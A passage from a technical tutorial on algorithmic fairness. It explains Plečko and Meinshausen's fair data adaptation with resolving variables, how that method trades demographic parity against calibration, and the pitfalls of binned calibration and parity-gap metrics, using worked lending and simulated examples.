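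He gives a counterexample in which a feature X follows a normal distribution in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ that may differ between groups. The predictor measures how far each person is from their own group's mean:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A.

Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between the value of X a person would have as a man and the value they would have as a woman. We never see both values for the same person, so we can't estimate ρ from data.

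If ρ = 1, a woman who is one standard deviation above the women's mean would also be one standard deviation above the men's mean if she were a man, and her prediction would not change. If ρ = 0.5, she would on average be only half a standard deviation above the men's mean. Plečko and Meinshausen's adaptation assumes that people keep their rank, which corresponds to ρ = 1 here.

Silva is right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter's other result still matters, because it means that in simple graphs a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity and so has the same conflict with calibration. In those graphs, a predictor with a parity gap therefore can't be counterfactually fair.

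Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that counterfactual fairness can correspond to other group criteria too, depending on how the data arose. They consider three situations:

- **Measurement error.** Race affects whether the authorities record a crime, but not whether someone commits one. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity.
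- **Selection on the outcome.** A hospital's records include people more often if they are ill, and also more often if they are rich. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to equalized odds.
- **Selection on the features.** A bank's records include only its own customers, who differ from other people in both their finances and their protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to sufficiency.

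Selection can break demographic parity. Suppose sex has no effect on income, but a bank attracts men of all incomes and only high-income women. A score based on income is counterfactually fair, because changing a customer's sex would not change their income, but the bank's female customers get higher scores on average. If repayment depends only on income, men and women with the same score still repay at the same rate.

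Anthis and Veitch tested these results on the Adult income data, using a simulated protected attribute and introducing each kind of bias artificially. They measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor was from each criterion, with zero meaning no difference between groups:

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
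| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the criterion that the theory predicts is the one closest to zero. The researchers built the data to fit their assumptions, so the experiment checks the theory but doesn't show how often real data follow this pattern.

One of those assumptions is *faithfulness*, which rules out causal effects that exactly cancel each other. Silva's predictor violates it because subtracting the group mean cancels the attribute's effect on X. Kilbertus and colleagues note that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors. A predictor trained to satisfy parity may therefore not be counterfactually fair, even in the measurement-error case.

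Anthis and Veitch also assume that the link between the protected attribute and the outcome is "purely spurious". Once we know someone's protected attribute and the features it doesn't influence, the features it does influence must add no information about the outcome. This excludes our loan example, where sex affects salary and salary affects repayment, and the Berkeley example, where sex affects the choice of department and the department affects admission. So a lender or a university can't use the correspondences to work out what follows from treating such a mediator as resolving.

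## How is the data adapted once the resolving variables are chosen?

Once a lender has chosen the resolving variables, it needs adapted values for the others. In the earlier loan example, we got these from two made-up equations by changing a woman's sex and keeping her noise terms. A real lender knows neither the equations nor the noise terms. *Fair data adaptation*, Plečko and Meinshausen's method, estimates the adapted values from recorded data. It replaces the noise term with a person's *quantile*, the share of comparable people with a lower value. For example, a woman with more education than 69% of women gets the education level of a man with more education than 69% of men.

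The method starts from a causal graph, a list of resolving variables and a baseline group, which for our lender is men (A = 0). It has four steps:

1. Set A to 0 for everyone.
2. Leave the resolving variables as they are, along with anything the protected attribute doesn't influence, such as age.
3. Go through the remaining descendants of A in causal order, so that each variable comes after its direct causes.
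4. For each variable, find the person's quantile among people with the same direct causes, including sex. Then look up the value at that quantile among people whose direct causes match the person's *adapted* ones.

If g gives the value of a variable V at quantile U for people with given direct causes, steps 3 and 4 replace

V = g(direct causes, U)

with

adapted V = g(adapted direct causes, U).

Men's records stay the same, because they are already in the baseline group.

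### One applicant under two choices

Take the woman with 13 years of education and a salary of $35,000. Suppose education follows a bell curve within each sex, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and salary follows a bell curve among people of the same sex and education, with a standard deviation of $2,000.

If no variable is resolving, the lender adapts education first. Women average 12 years of education, so a woman with 13 is half a standard deviation above the average and has more education than 69% of women. Men average 14 years, and a man at the same percentile has 15, so her adapted education is 15 years. The lender then adapts her salary. Women with 13 years of education earn $33,000 on average, and she earns more than 84% of them. Men with 15 years earn $40,000 on average, and her adapted salary is $42,000, which is more than 84% of them earn.

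If education is resolving, it stays at 13 and the lender adapts only her salary. She still earns more than 84% of women with 13 years of education, but the lender now compares her with men who have 13 years too. They average $36,000, so her adapted salary is $38,000. In symbols, with salaries in thousands:

P(education ≤ 13 | women) = P(education ≤ 15 | men) = 0.69

P(salary ≤ 35 | women, 13 years) = P(salary ≤ 42 | men, 15 years) = 0.84

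P(salary ≤ 35 | women, 13 years) = P(salary ≤ 38 | men, 13 years) = 0.84

These salaries match the ones we got by keeping her noise terms only because men's and women's salaries are equally spread out. If salaries among men with 15 years of education had a standard deviation of $4,000, her salary at the same quantile would be $44,000.

Labelling one variable as resolving can affect how another is adapted. If education were the only direct cause of salary, making education resolving would leave salary unchanged too, as Plečko and Meinshausen point out for one of their simulated examples. If the lender instead treated salary as resolving but not education, our applicant would have 15 years of education and a salary of $35,000, which fewer than 1 in 100 men with that education earn. A model trained on the original records would have had very few examples of people like her.

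### What the method guarantees

We can treat $42,000 as the salary she would have had as a man only if we assume *quantile preservation*, which means that a person's quantiles would stay the same if their protected attribute changed. Plečko and Meinshausen prove two guarantees, and only one of them depends on this assumption.

The first is about the population. If we set everyone's protected attribute to a and hold the resolving variables at r, the predictions have the same distribution whichever group a stands for:

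Ŷ(A = 0, R = r) has the same distribution as Ŷ(A = 1, R = r), for every r.

With no resolving variables, this is the demographic parity result from the previous section. The proof relies on quantiles being spread evenly from 0% to 100% within each group. For example, a tenth of women are in the bottom tenth of women for education, just as a tenth of men are in the bottom tenth of men. Looking up the women's quantiles in the men's distribution therefore reproduces the men's distribution. The same holds for salary at each level of education, and for the remaining variables in the graph.

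This guarantee doesn't require preserving quantiles. The lender could reverse the women's quantiles, giving the most educated woman the education of the least educated man. The adapted data would still satisfy parity, but the predictions for women would be very inaccurate.

The second guarantee is that, if quantile preservation is true, each person's prediction would have been the same in either group, with their resolving variables held fixed. This is a version of counterfactual fairness that allows for resolving variables.

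Both guarantees assume that the graph is right, that no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, and that the lender has estimated the quantiles accurately.

### Why keep people in the same order?

Many ways of adapting the women's data would give it the men's distribution. Plečko and Meinshausen choose quantile matching partly because it changes the data as little as possible. This is a result from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change.

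Suppose two women have 12 and 14 years of education and two men have 14 and 16. Quantile matching moves the first woman from 12 to 14 and the second from 14 to 16. The alternative is to move the first woman from 12 to 16 and leave the second at 14. The squared changes add up to 8 under quantile matching and 16 under the alternative, but the changes in years add up to 4 under both. In general, quantile matching minimizes the total when each distance is raised to a power of at least 1, and it is the only option that does so when the power is greater than 1.

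This result covers one variable at a time. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024), in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, connect the method to a known construction that transports variables one after another, each conditional on the ones before. The causal graph determines the order. They describe the result as "marginally optimal" because each step makes the smallest change to its own variable, but the steps together may not make the smallest possible change to the whole record. Optimizing the whole record at once is usually much harder to compute, and the result is harder to interpret.

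A second argument for quantile matching is about fairness to individuals. Plečko and Meinshausen find the assumption that people keep their quantiles appealing when a person's quantile reflects effort that the other variables don't explain. It would then be hard to justify moving a very successful woman down the ranking because the lender had imagined her as a man. The optimal transport result doesn't establish whether people really would keep their quantiles.

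### Estimating the quantiles

A lender with a few thousand records may have only a handful of women with exactly 13 years of education, so it has to estimate their salary distribution with a model. *fairadapt* (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024) describes a free package for the R programming language with three ways to do this. The default is a quantile regression forest, which combines many decision trees to estimate a whole distribution rather than just an average. The others are linear quantile regression and a neural network. On a dataset with 500 training and 500 test records, the neural network took about 100 times as long as the forest. Linear regression was the fastest, but in a simulation with curved relationships, Plečko and Meinshausen found it had trouble removing the whole gap.

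The package's main demonstration uses made-up data on university applicants. Gender affects school achievement and an admission test, and these affect a final score. The baseline group is women, so the package adapts the men's records. Before adaptation, women's mean final score is 0.70 lower than men's. Adaptation reduces the difference to 0.07 if no variable is resolving and to 0.30 if the test is. To make the test resolving, the user adds its name to a list, and the loop then skips it.

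The package can also work from a causal ordering of the variables instead of a full graph. It then treats every earlier variable as a possible cause of each later one. In the demonstration, this includes a direct influence of gender on the final score that the supplied graph left out, and the remaining difference is only 0.006.

The 2024 version relaxes two of the original assumptions. The protected attribute may now share unmeasured causes with other variables, such as age, and the noise terms of different variables may be correlated. The adaptation still can't be computed for some graphs, for instance if a hidden factor affects both the protected attribute and a variable that the attribute directly influences. The protected attribute must have exactly two values. The package also works only with whole variables, so it can't handle the partly resolving variables described earlier. A newer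 method, *CausalPre* (2025), is designed to work without a graph supplied in advance by extracting the fair relationships from the data.

### Why the labels need adapting too

To train a predictor, the lender needs past applicants' outcomes, known as *labels*. Adapting the features but not the labels can bring back the influence that adaptation removed.

Suppose the lender treats height as resolving, although height has no effect on repayment. Women repay less often because they earn less. Adaptation removes the gender difference in salaries, but the original labels still reflect it. A model trained on the adapted data to predict those labels will give shorter people lower scores, because taller people, most of whom are men, repay more often.

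Plečko and Meinshausen demonstrate the problem with a linear example. A feature X is half a point higher on average in group 0 than in group 1, and the outcome is half of X plus noise. A resolving variable R also differs between the groups but has no effect on the outcome. Adaptation raises X by half a point for everyone in group 1, so the original outcome becomes

Y = ½ × adapted X − ¼A + noise.

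The adapted X contains no information about A, but R does. A linear regression on both therefore gives R a nonzero weight and predicts higher outcomes for group 0. The size of this gap depends on how well R predicts the group. If the protected attribute accounts for half of the variance in R, the gap is half of ¼, or 0.125. The predictor still satisfies the population guarantee, because the guarantee only compares people with the same value of R.

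To rule this out, the researchers place a limit on the gap that resolving variables can cause, which they call the *resolver-induced parity gap*. For a score Ŷ, the condition is

E[Ŷ(A = 0) − Ŷ(A = 1)] ≤ E[Y(A = 0) − Y(A = 0, R = R(1))].

The left side is the predictor's parity gap. On the right, Y(A = 0) is the outcome if everyone were in group 0. The other term is the outcome if everyone were in group 0 but had the resolving values they would have had in group 1. The difference between these two terms is the effect of the resolving variables alone. In the linear example this effect is zero, so the predictor breaks the limit.

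The limit can also be nonzero. If an employer uses our earlier equations to predict salary, with education as the resolving variable, the limit is $4,000, the part of the salary gap that comes through education.

The limit applies to scores rather than decisions because a threshold can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in decisions. If nearly all men score about 0.58 and nearly all women about 0.42, the mean scores differ by only 0.16. But with a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve almost all the men and almost none of the women.

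Plečko and Meinshausen recommend two ways of training a predictor:

- **Train on the original data.** The model learns from the original features and labels, with the protected attribute as an input.
- **Train on the adapted data.** The model learns from the adapted features and the adapted labels.

In both cases, the lender adapts each new applicant's features before making a prediction. The first approach works because the model learns how repayment depends on sex as well as on the other features. When the lender enters A = 0 and a woman's adapted record, the model predicts whether a man with that record would repay. The lender must train on sex and all the other features, because if one is left out, the rest could act as proxies for it.

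The second approach works because the best possible score has the same mean as the labels it is trained to predict. The adapted labels in group a have a mean of E[Y(A = 0, R = R(a))], and subtracting the mean for group 1 from the mean for group 0 gives the right side of the condition. With a finite sample, the gap may slightly exceed the limit by chance. The two approaches performed similarly in simulations, and the researchers suggest trying both and keeping the one with the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

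The 2019 preprint advises against combining adapted features with original labels. The 2020 journal version treats this limit as optional, for readers who think resolving variables should cause no larger gap than their actual effect on the outcome justifies. The preprint's stricter view seems more convincing. Calling height resolving means accepting that men are taller, but that does not seem to justify using height as a proxy for sex.

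Adapting the labels also changes what it means for a score to be calibrated. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, study an imagined world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. Base rates are equal there, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity can all hold at once. The researchers approximated this world with fairadapt and a second method, and found that the criteria no longer conflicted in simulations or on US mortgage data.

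Demographic parity and calibration stop conflicting only because the outcomes have been changed. If no variable is treated as resolving, our lender's adapted labels would show 60 of the 100 women repaying. A score that averages 0.60 for women would fit those labels, but only 40 of the women would actually repay, so the score would still be 0.20 too high on average. Leininger and colleagues justify the adapted outcomes by assuming that the base-rate gap comes entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. A lender that accepts this assumption has a reason to prefer parity, but it will still lose money on unpaid loans that the adapted labels count as repaid.

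### Variables with only a few values

Quantile matching gives a single answer only when a variable is continuous. If a record shows only whether someone finished school, everyone who did has the same value, so the record can't be used to rank them.

Suppose a yes-or-no feature X equals 1 for 50% of men and 40% of women. Of 100 women, 60 have X = 0, and 10 of them must change to 1 for the groups to match. The data don't determine which 10, so the method chooses at random, giving each of the 60 a one-in-six chance of being changed.

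Giving all 60 women an X of 1/6 would produce parity in mean scores but not in decisions. If the outcome always equals X, these women would have a score of 1/6 and the other 40 women a score of 1, so the mean score would be 0.50 for both sexes. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the lender would approve 40 women and 50 men. Changing X to 1 for all 60 women would also fail parity, since every woman would then get a loan.

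The same approach applies to variables with more values. For an ordered variable, such as the number of past offences, the method again turns one distribution into the other with the smallest total penalty, where large changes are penalised more than small ones. For categories without a natural order, such as occupations, the user can rank them by how often people in the baseline group in each category have the outcome. If no ranking makes sense, the method penalises every change equally, and there may be several equally good solutions.

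Randomisation weakens the guarantee for individuals. Quantile preservation no longer implies that a woman's prediction would have been the same if she had been a man, only that her chances of each prediction would have been the same. Two women with identical records may get different decisions, and one woman may get different decisions if the lender runs the program twice. Averaging her predictions over many runs would give steadier results, but Plečko and colleagues warn that the averaged predictions are no longer guaranteed to meet the fairness criterion. The lender would rarely need to draw at random if it recorded exact incomes instead of only whether each person earns above some cut-off, because far fewer people would share a value.

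Labels are often yes-or-no values too, so training on adapted data adds more randomness. Our lender would have to choose 20 of the 60 women who defaulted at random and relabel them as having repaid. Training on the original data avoids this relabelling, though the lender may still have to randomise some of the new applicants' features.

### Choosing the baseline group

So far men have been the baseline, but the lender could have chosen women. Plečko and Meinshausen call the choice somewhat arbitrary, although it affects how many people get a positive prediction. A predictor of reoffending forecasts fewer new offences when the baseline is white defendants rather than non-white defendants, because the recorded reoffending rate is lower among white defendants.

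In a hypothetical pay review, Plečko and colleagues use 2018 US census data to estimate what male government employees would earn if they were women. The package lowers a 38-year-old man's salary from $99,000 to about $82,000, and a 64-year-old man's from $43,000 to about $36,000. Women are the baseline, so their salaries don't change.

For our lender, the baseline also determines whose scores are miscalibrated. If no variables are resolving and men are the baseline, all the error is in the women's scores, as in the example above. If women are the baseline, both groups have a mean score of 0.40, so the women's scores can be calibrated, but the men's are 0.20 too low on average.

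The method randomises values only for people outside the baseline group. If the baseline is the advantaged group, the random changes tend to help disadvantaged people. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest that some may accept this as positive discrimination.

They also propose a way to avoid choosing a baseline. The lender adapts everyone's data twice, once to each group, and joins the two versions of each person's record. It then trains two models on the joined records, one to predict the outcome in the men's version and the other to predict the outcome in the women's version. The final score is the average of the two predictions. Both groups would have a mean score of 0.50, which splits the error equally between men and women, as the half-and-half score did.

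### Adapted criminal records

Plečko and Meinshausen also applied the method to the COMPAS data, with white defendants as the baseline. They print several records before and after adaptation, all belonging to non-white men aged 30. Here are three of them:

| Person | Juvenile felonies, before and after | Prior offences, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 646 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 5 |
| 807 | 0 → 0 | 17 → 13 |
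| 1425 | 2 → 0 | 20 → 11 |

The journal version calls the adapted record a person's *fair twin*. The researchers suggest that fair twins could help explain decisions, because a court could tell a defendant what his record would have been had he been white, and what prediction followed from it. Such an explanation depends on quantile preservation. Because offence counts are whole numbers, part of each change may also come from a random draw.

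Person 1425 began with more prior offences than person 807 but ended with fewer. This can happen because the method preserves quantiles only among people with the same direct causes. In the graph for these data, juvenile offences influence later ones. The method therefore ranks person 1425's 20 prior offences among non-white men of his age with the same juvenile record. It then looks up that quantile among white men of his age with his adapted juvenile record, which has no felonies. His count falls both because of race and because adaptation removed his juvenile felonies.

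## How is a predictor's place between the two criteria measured?

A lender that has adapted its data will want to know how far its predictor is from demographic parity and from calibration. Researchers measure the two distances separately and add accuracy or AUC to show how well the predictor works. Each of these measures has versions that give different results, and some versions can show a gap where none exists or miss a real one.

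### The parity gap

For decisions at a threshold t, the parity gap is

P(S > t | A = 0) − P(S > t | A = 1).

For scores, it is the difference between the group means:

E[S | A = 0] − E[S | A = 1].

The second gap is the average of the first over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because a person who scores 0.8 is above 80% of those thresholds. For example, under our lender's original score, thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6 approve 70 men and 40 women, a gap of 0.30. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 approve 60 men and 20 women, a gap of 0.40. All other thresholds approve everyone or no one, so the gap is 0. The average is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20, which is the gap in mean scores.

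A mean-score gap of zero can hide differences in approval rates that favour one group at some thresholds and the other group at others. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with eleven people. In group 0, four people score 0.4 and one scores 0.9. In group 1, all six score 0.5. Both groups have a mean of 0.5, so the mean-score gap is zero. But a threshold of 0.45 approves 20% of group 0 and all of group 1, while a threshold of 0.6 approves 20% of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

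A zero gap at one threshold can also be misleading, because the gap may be large at another. In another of the paper's examples, group 0 has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and group 1 has 0.45 and 0.65. A threshold of 0.5 approves one person from each group. If the lender raises it to 0.6, only the person with 0.65 is approved, and the gap becomes 50 percentage points (the paper misprints this as 0.67). Lenders and universities do change their thresholds, for instance when the number of places varies from year to year.

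Han and colleagues propose averaging the absolute gap over all thresholds, which gives the area between the two groups' cumulative distribution curves. This area is zero only if the two distributions match. In the example with eleven people it is 0.16, because the gap is 0.80 over a tenth of the range and 0.20 over four-tenths. They trained a neural network on US census employment data with a penalty on the gap in mean scores. The penalty brought the men's and women's means close together but left the shapes of the two distributions visibly different. When they re-evaluated existing fair models with the new measures, the conflict between fairness and accuracy looked stronger than before.

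The area includes the gaps at every threshold, even if a lender only makes decisions at 0.5, and it doesn't show which group loses. It makes sense to report the signed gap at the threshold in use, and to add the area if the threshold might change.

### Three ways to measure miscalibration

Plečko and Meinshausen measure calibration with what they call the *k-level calibration score*. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into k bins of equal width and compute the share of people in each bin who have the outcome, separately for the two groups. If these shares are c₀ᵢ and c₁ᵢ in bin i, the score is

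(1/k) × Σᵢ |c₀ᵢ − c₁ᵢ|.

Strictly speaking, this measures sufficiency, because it compares the groups with each other without checking whether people who score 0.8 have the outcome 80% of the time. The journal version renames it an "inter-group" measure and acknowledges that it isn't strictly a measure of calibration.

*Expected calibration error* does make that check. For group a, with nₐ people of whom nₐᵢ fall in bin i, *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, defines it as

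ECEₐ = Σᵢ (nₐᵢ / nₐ) × |outcome rate in bin i − mean score in bin i|.

This is the binned version of the calibration error calₐ from earlier. It weights each bin by the number of people in it, whereas the k-level score weights all bins equally.

The third measure is the *integrated predictive parity measure*, or iPPM. Plečko and Bareinboim start from the difference in outcome rates at a given prediction,

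P(Y = 1 | A = 1, S = s) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, S = s),

and average it over the predictions. In their simulations, they sort everyone by prediction into 20 bins of equal size, take the difference in each bin and average the 20 results. For a predictor trained without a fairness constraint, the average moved towards zero as they increased the sample from 1,000 to 10,000. The differences keep their signs, so they can cancel.

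We can compare the three measures by applying them to four of our lender's scores, treating each distinct score value as its own bin. The last row shows the lender that picks 50 men at random and 50 women with perfect foresight, and assigns 0.7 to those it approves and 0.3 to those it refuses.

| Score | Calibration error, men and women | k-level score | iPPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
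| Original, halved | 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-and-half | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Random men, perfectly chosen women | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Only the expected calibration error shows that the halved scores are wrong. The iPPM is the same for the last two rows because, in the last one, a difference of +20 points among approved applicants partly cancels one of −60 points among refused applicants. Any score that satisfies exact parity has an iPPM equal in size to the base-rate gap, so the iPPM can't be used to choose between such scores.

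All three measures give one number across all scores. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead measures the difference between groups at each score. This is useful near the lender's threshold, where a small change in the score changes the decision. It also shows where a decision-maker who can see an applicant's group has the strongest incentive to use that information.

### What the bins can hide or invent

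A score can take thousands of values, so there are usually too few people at any one value to estimate an outcome rate. Grouping nearby scores into bins puts enough people in each bin to estimate a rate, but it introduces several other problems.

Wide bins can make a calibrated score look unfair. With k = 2, the upper bin contains everyone the lender approves at a threshold of 0.5, and 77% of the men and 70% of the women in that bin repay. The k-level score is therefore 0.036, although the lender's original score is perfectly calibrated.

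Expected calibration error avoids this mistake because it compares the outcome rate with the mean score of the same people, and the two match at 77% for the men and 70% for the women. With wide bins, however, it can miss real miscalibration. If the lender swapped the scores of the 20 women at 0.8 and the 20 women at 0.6, all 40 scores would be off by 0.20. But if all 40 women were in one bin, their mean score and outcome rate would both still be 0.70, and the measured error would be zero.

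Narrow bins contain few people, so chance differences can look like miscalibration. If everyone in a bin has a 50% chance of the outcome, regardless of group, and the bin contains ten people from each group, the two groups' observed rates will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. With 100 people from each group, the average difference falls to about 6 points. Plečko and Meinshausen state that the k-level score of a calibrated predictor tends to zero as k grows, but this requires the number of people in each bin to grow too.

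The k-level formula also has no rule for empty bins. The half-and-half score takes only two values, so eight bins are empty when k = 10. Counting them as zeros gives a k-level score of 0.04, compared with 0.20 when k = 2.

Bins with equal numbers of people are never empty, but they can split people who have the same score. For example, 48 of the 60 men who scored 0.8 repay. If the lender's file lists those 48 first and a program cuts the list into six bins of ten, the repayment rate will be 100% in the first four bins, 80% in the fifth and zero in the sixth. The expected calibration error for these men will then be 0.27, when it should be zero.

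*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked media, reports a case of this problem. A preliminary version found significant differences in calibration between subgroups. Correcting how the program handled tied scores reduced the measured error of every subgroup by a factor of two to four, and none of the differences remained significant. The distortion was worst for small subgroups, which are often the ones an audit is meant to protect.

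Calibration error measured over the whole population, like overall accuracy, can hide large errors in a small group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore divides each group's error by the group's share of the population and reports the result for the worst group. *KAISEN* reports both the largest error in any bin and the average error, and computes the average with equal-width and equal-count bins to check whether the two averages agree.

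### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the outcome, P(Ŷ = Y). At a threshold of 0.5, the lender's original score is 77% accurate and the half-and-half score is 70% accurate.

Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which doesn't suit a lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Accuracy can also be high for a useless predictor if the outcome is rare. In the Adult data that Zhao and Gordon used, a predictor that classified everyone as earning less than $50,000 would be correct for 69% of men and 89% of women, and it would satisfy demographic parity.

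AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half:

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ × P(S⁺ = S⁻).

Random scores have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The lender's original score has an AUC of 0.79, and the half-and-half score has 0.70. AUC needs no bins, but it does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged.

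The AUC for a whole population combines comparisons within groups and between them. For the lender's original score, the AUC is 0.78 among men and 0.77 among women, both lower than the overall 0.79. Comparisons between a man and a woman raise the overall figure because men have higher scores on average and repay more often. *KAISEN* computes the AUC within each group and reports the difference, to check whether the predictor ranks the members of one group less accurately than those of the other.

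### From parity to calibration in five steps

Plečko and Meinshausen use a simulated dataset, Synthetic A, to show how resolving variables move a predictor from demographic parity to calibration. Half the people are in each group, and everyone has five features:

Xᵢ = 1/8 − A/4 + εᵢ, for i = 1 to 5

P(Y = 1 | X) = expit(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅).

The noise terms εᵢ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The function expit(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ) converts any number to a probability and maps 0 to 0.5.

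Each feature averages 1/8 in group 0 and −1/8 in group 1. The sum of the features, which we call the *index*, has a mean of 0.625 in group 0 and −0.625 in group 1, and a variance of 5 in each group.

With group 0 as the baseline, adaptation adds 1/4 to every non-resolving feature of the people in group 1. If r of the five features are resolving, group 1's adapted index has a mean of 0.625 − 0.25r. A model with enough training data would learn the formula for the outcome, so each person's score would be expit of their adapted index. A threshold of 0.5 approves everyone whose adapted index is above zero. The parity gap is therefore

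Φ(0.625/√5) − Φ((0.625 − 0.25r)/√5),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Calibration is just as easy to work out. Group 0's features don't change, so its scores are the true probabilities whatever r is. In group 1, adaptation has raised everyone's index by 0.25(5 − r). Someone in that group with a score of 0.5 has an adapted index of zero, and their real probability of having the outcome is

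expit(−0.25(5 − r)).

The table gives the results for each r, with gaps and errors in percentage points:

| Resolving features | Parity gap at 0.5 | Mean-score gap | Group 1's outcome rate at a score of 0.5 | Shortfall | Group 1's calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.3% | 27.7 | 17.5 | 76.8% |
| 1 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 26.9% | 23.1 | 14.0 | 77.9% |
| 2 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 32.1% | 17.9 | 10.5 | 78.8% |
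| 3 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 37.8% | 12.2 | 7.0 | 79.5% |
| 4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 43.8% | 6.2 | 3.5 | 79.9% |
| 5 | 22.0 | 17.5 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |

Each new resolving feature widens the parity gap by a little over 4 points and reduces miscalibration. The mean-score gap and group 1's calibration error always add up to 17.5 points, which is the base-rate gap (58.8% of group 0 and 41.2% of group 1 have the outcome). No score can have a smaller sum, as we saw earlier, so adaptation here achieves the best possible trade-off between these two measures.

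All the miscalibration is in group 1, the adapted group. With no resolving features, only 22% of people in group 1 who score 0.5 have the outcome, compared with 50% of people in group 0 with the same score. Group 1 is also the only group that loses accuracy. Its accuracy is about 74% with no resolving features and 80% with five, while group 0's stays at 80%.

With enough people and narrow enough bins, the k-level score would fall from 0.198 with no resolving features to 0.042 with four and zero with five. With no resolving features, the k-level score is higher than the calibration error of 0.175 because it weights every part of the range equally. The shortfall is largest for scores in the middle of the range, but 55% of people in this case score below 0.2 or above 0.8.

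AUC rises only from about 0.868 to 0.885. The index has a total variance of 5.39, of which 5 comes from differences between people in the same group and only 0.39 from the difference between the group means. Adaptation removes at most the 0.39. It doesn't change anyone's rank within their group, because everyone in group 1 gets the same increase. The AUC within each group is therefore about 0.880 for every choice of resolving features, and all of the change in overall AUC comes from comparisons between the groups.

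These figures assume perfect adaptation and unlimited data. To test the method itself, Plečko and Meinshausen generated 5,000 training and 5,000 test records, adapted them with fairadapt and trained a logistic regression, treating one more feature as resolving at each step. They repeated the experiment ten times. As in the table, the parity gap and AUC rose with each step and the calibration score fell. With about 2,500 test records in each group, chance moves the parity gap by about 1.4 points in a single run, so steps of more than 4 points are clearly distinguishable from chance over ten runs.

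The table compares scores with people's actual outcomes. If we used the adapted outcomes instead, the predictor with no resolving features would be calibrated in both groups and 80% accurate. Anyone reporting a predictor's calibration or accuracy after adaptation should therefore state which outcomes they used.

### When one choice settles another

In Synthetic A, the features don't influence each other. Plečko and Meinshausen's second dataset, Synthetic B, has three features, one of which depends on another:

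X₁ = 1/8 − A/4 + ε₁

X₂ = 1/8 − A/4 + ε₂

X₃ = X₂/4 + ε₃

P(Y = 1 | X) = expit(X₁ + X₂ + X₃).

The protected attribute affects X₃ only through X₂, so X₃ is resolving whenever X₂ is, as in the earlier example of education and salary. The preprint's text has X₁ in place of X₂ here, but the equations make X₂ the parent of X₃, and the error is corrected in the journal version.

The researchers tried all eight sets of resolving variables, again with ten runs and 5,000 training and test records. Making X₁ and X₂ resolving gave almost the same results as making all three resolving, and X₂ alone gave almost the same results as X₂ and X₃. We can calculate the values for perfect adaptation as before, in percentage points:

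| Resolving variables | Parity gap at 0.5 | Group 1's shortfall at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.7 |
| X₃ | 1.3 | 12.2 |
| X₁ | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| X₂, or X₂ and X₃, or X₁ and X₃ | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| X₁ and X₂, or all three | 11.8 | 0 |

The eight sets produce only five different predictors. The number of resolving variables is a poor guide to the result, since X₂ alone has a larger effect than X₁ alone and five times the effect of X₃.

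In the fourth row, two different choices of resolving variables happen to produce the same scores. If X₂ is resolving, adaptation adds 1/4 to group 1's X₁. If X₁ and X₃ are resolving, it adds 1/4 to group 1's X₂ instead. The scores match because the outcome depends on the sum of the features. But the two choices rest on opposite judgements about whether the attribute's influence on X₁ and X₂ is acceptable, and nobody could tell from even a complete set of measurements which judgement the designer had made.

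### How a threshold changes the gap

In Synthetic A with all five features resolving, the gap is 17.5 points in mean scores but 22.0 points in decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) examines how much of a gap in decisions comes from the threshold.

In their simplest example, a company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants in the past. It trains a predictor that knows only each applicant's sex, so every woman scores 0.49 and every man 0.51. At a threshold of 0.5, the company hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100. This decision rule matches the past decisions only 51% of the time, but no other rule would match them more often.

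To separate the two sources of the gap, they define the *margin complement*, which is the change in a person's prediction when the threshold turns a score into a yes or no:

M = Ŷ − S.

For a man in this example, M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49, and for a woman it is 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. The gap in decisions is always the gap in mean scores plus the gap in mean margin complements, here 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. For our lender's original score, the men's approval rate of 0.70 is 0.10 above their mean score, while the women's approval rate and mean score are both 0.40. So 0.20 of the 0.30 gap in decisions comes from the scores and 0.10 comes from the threshold.

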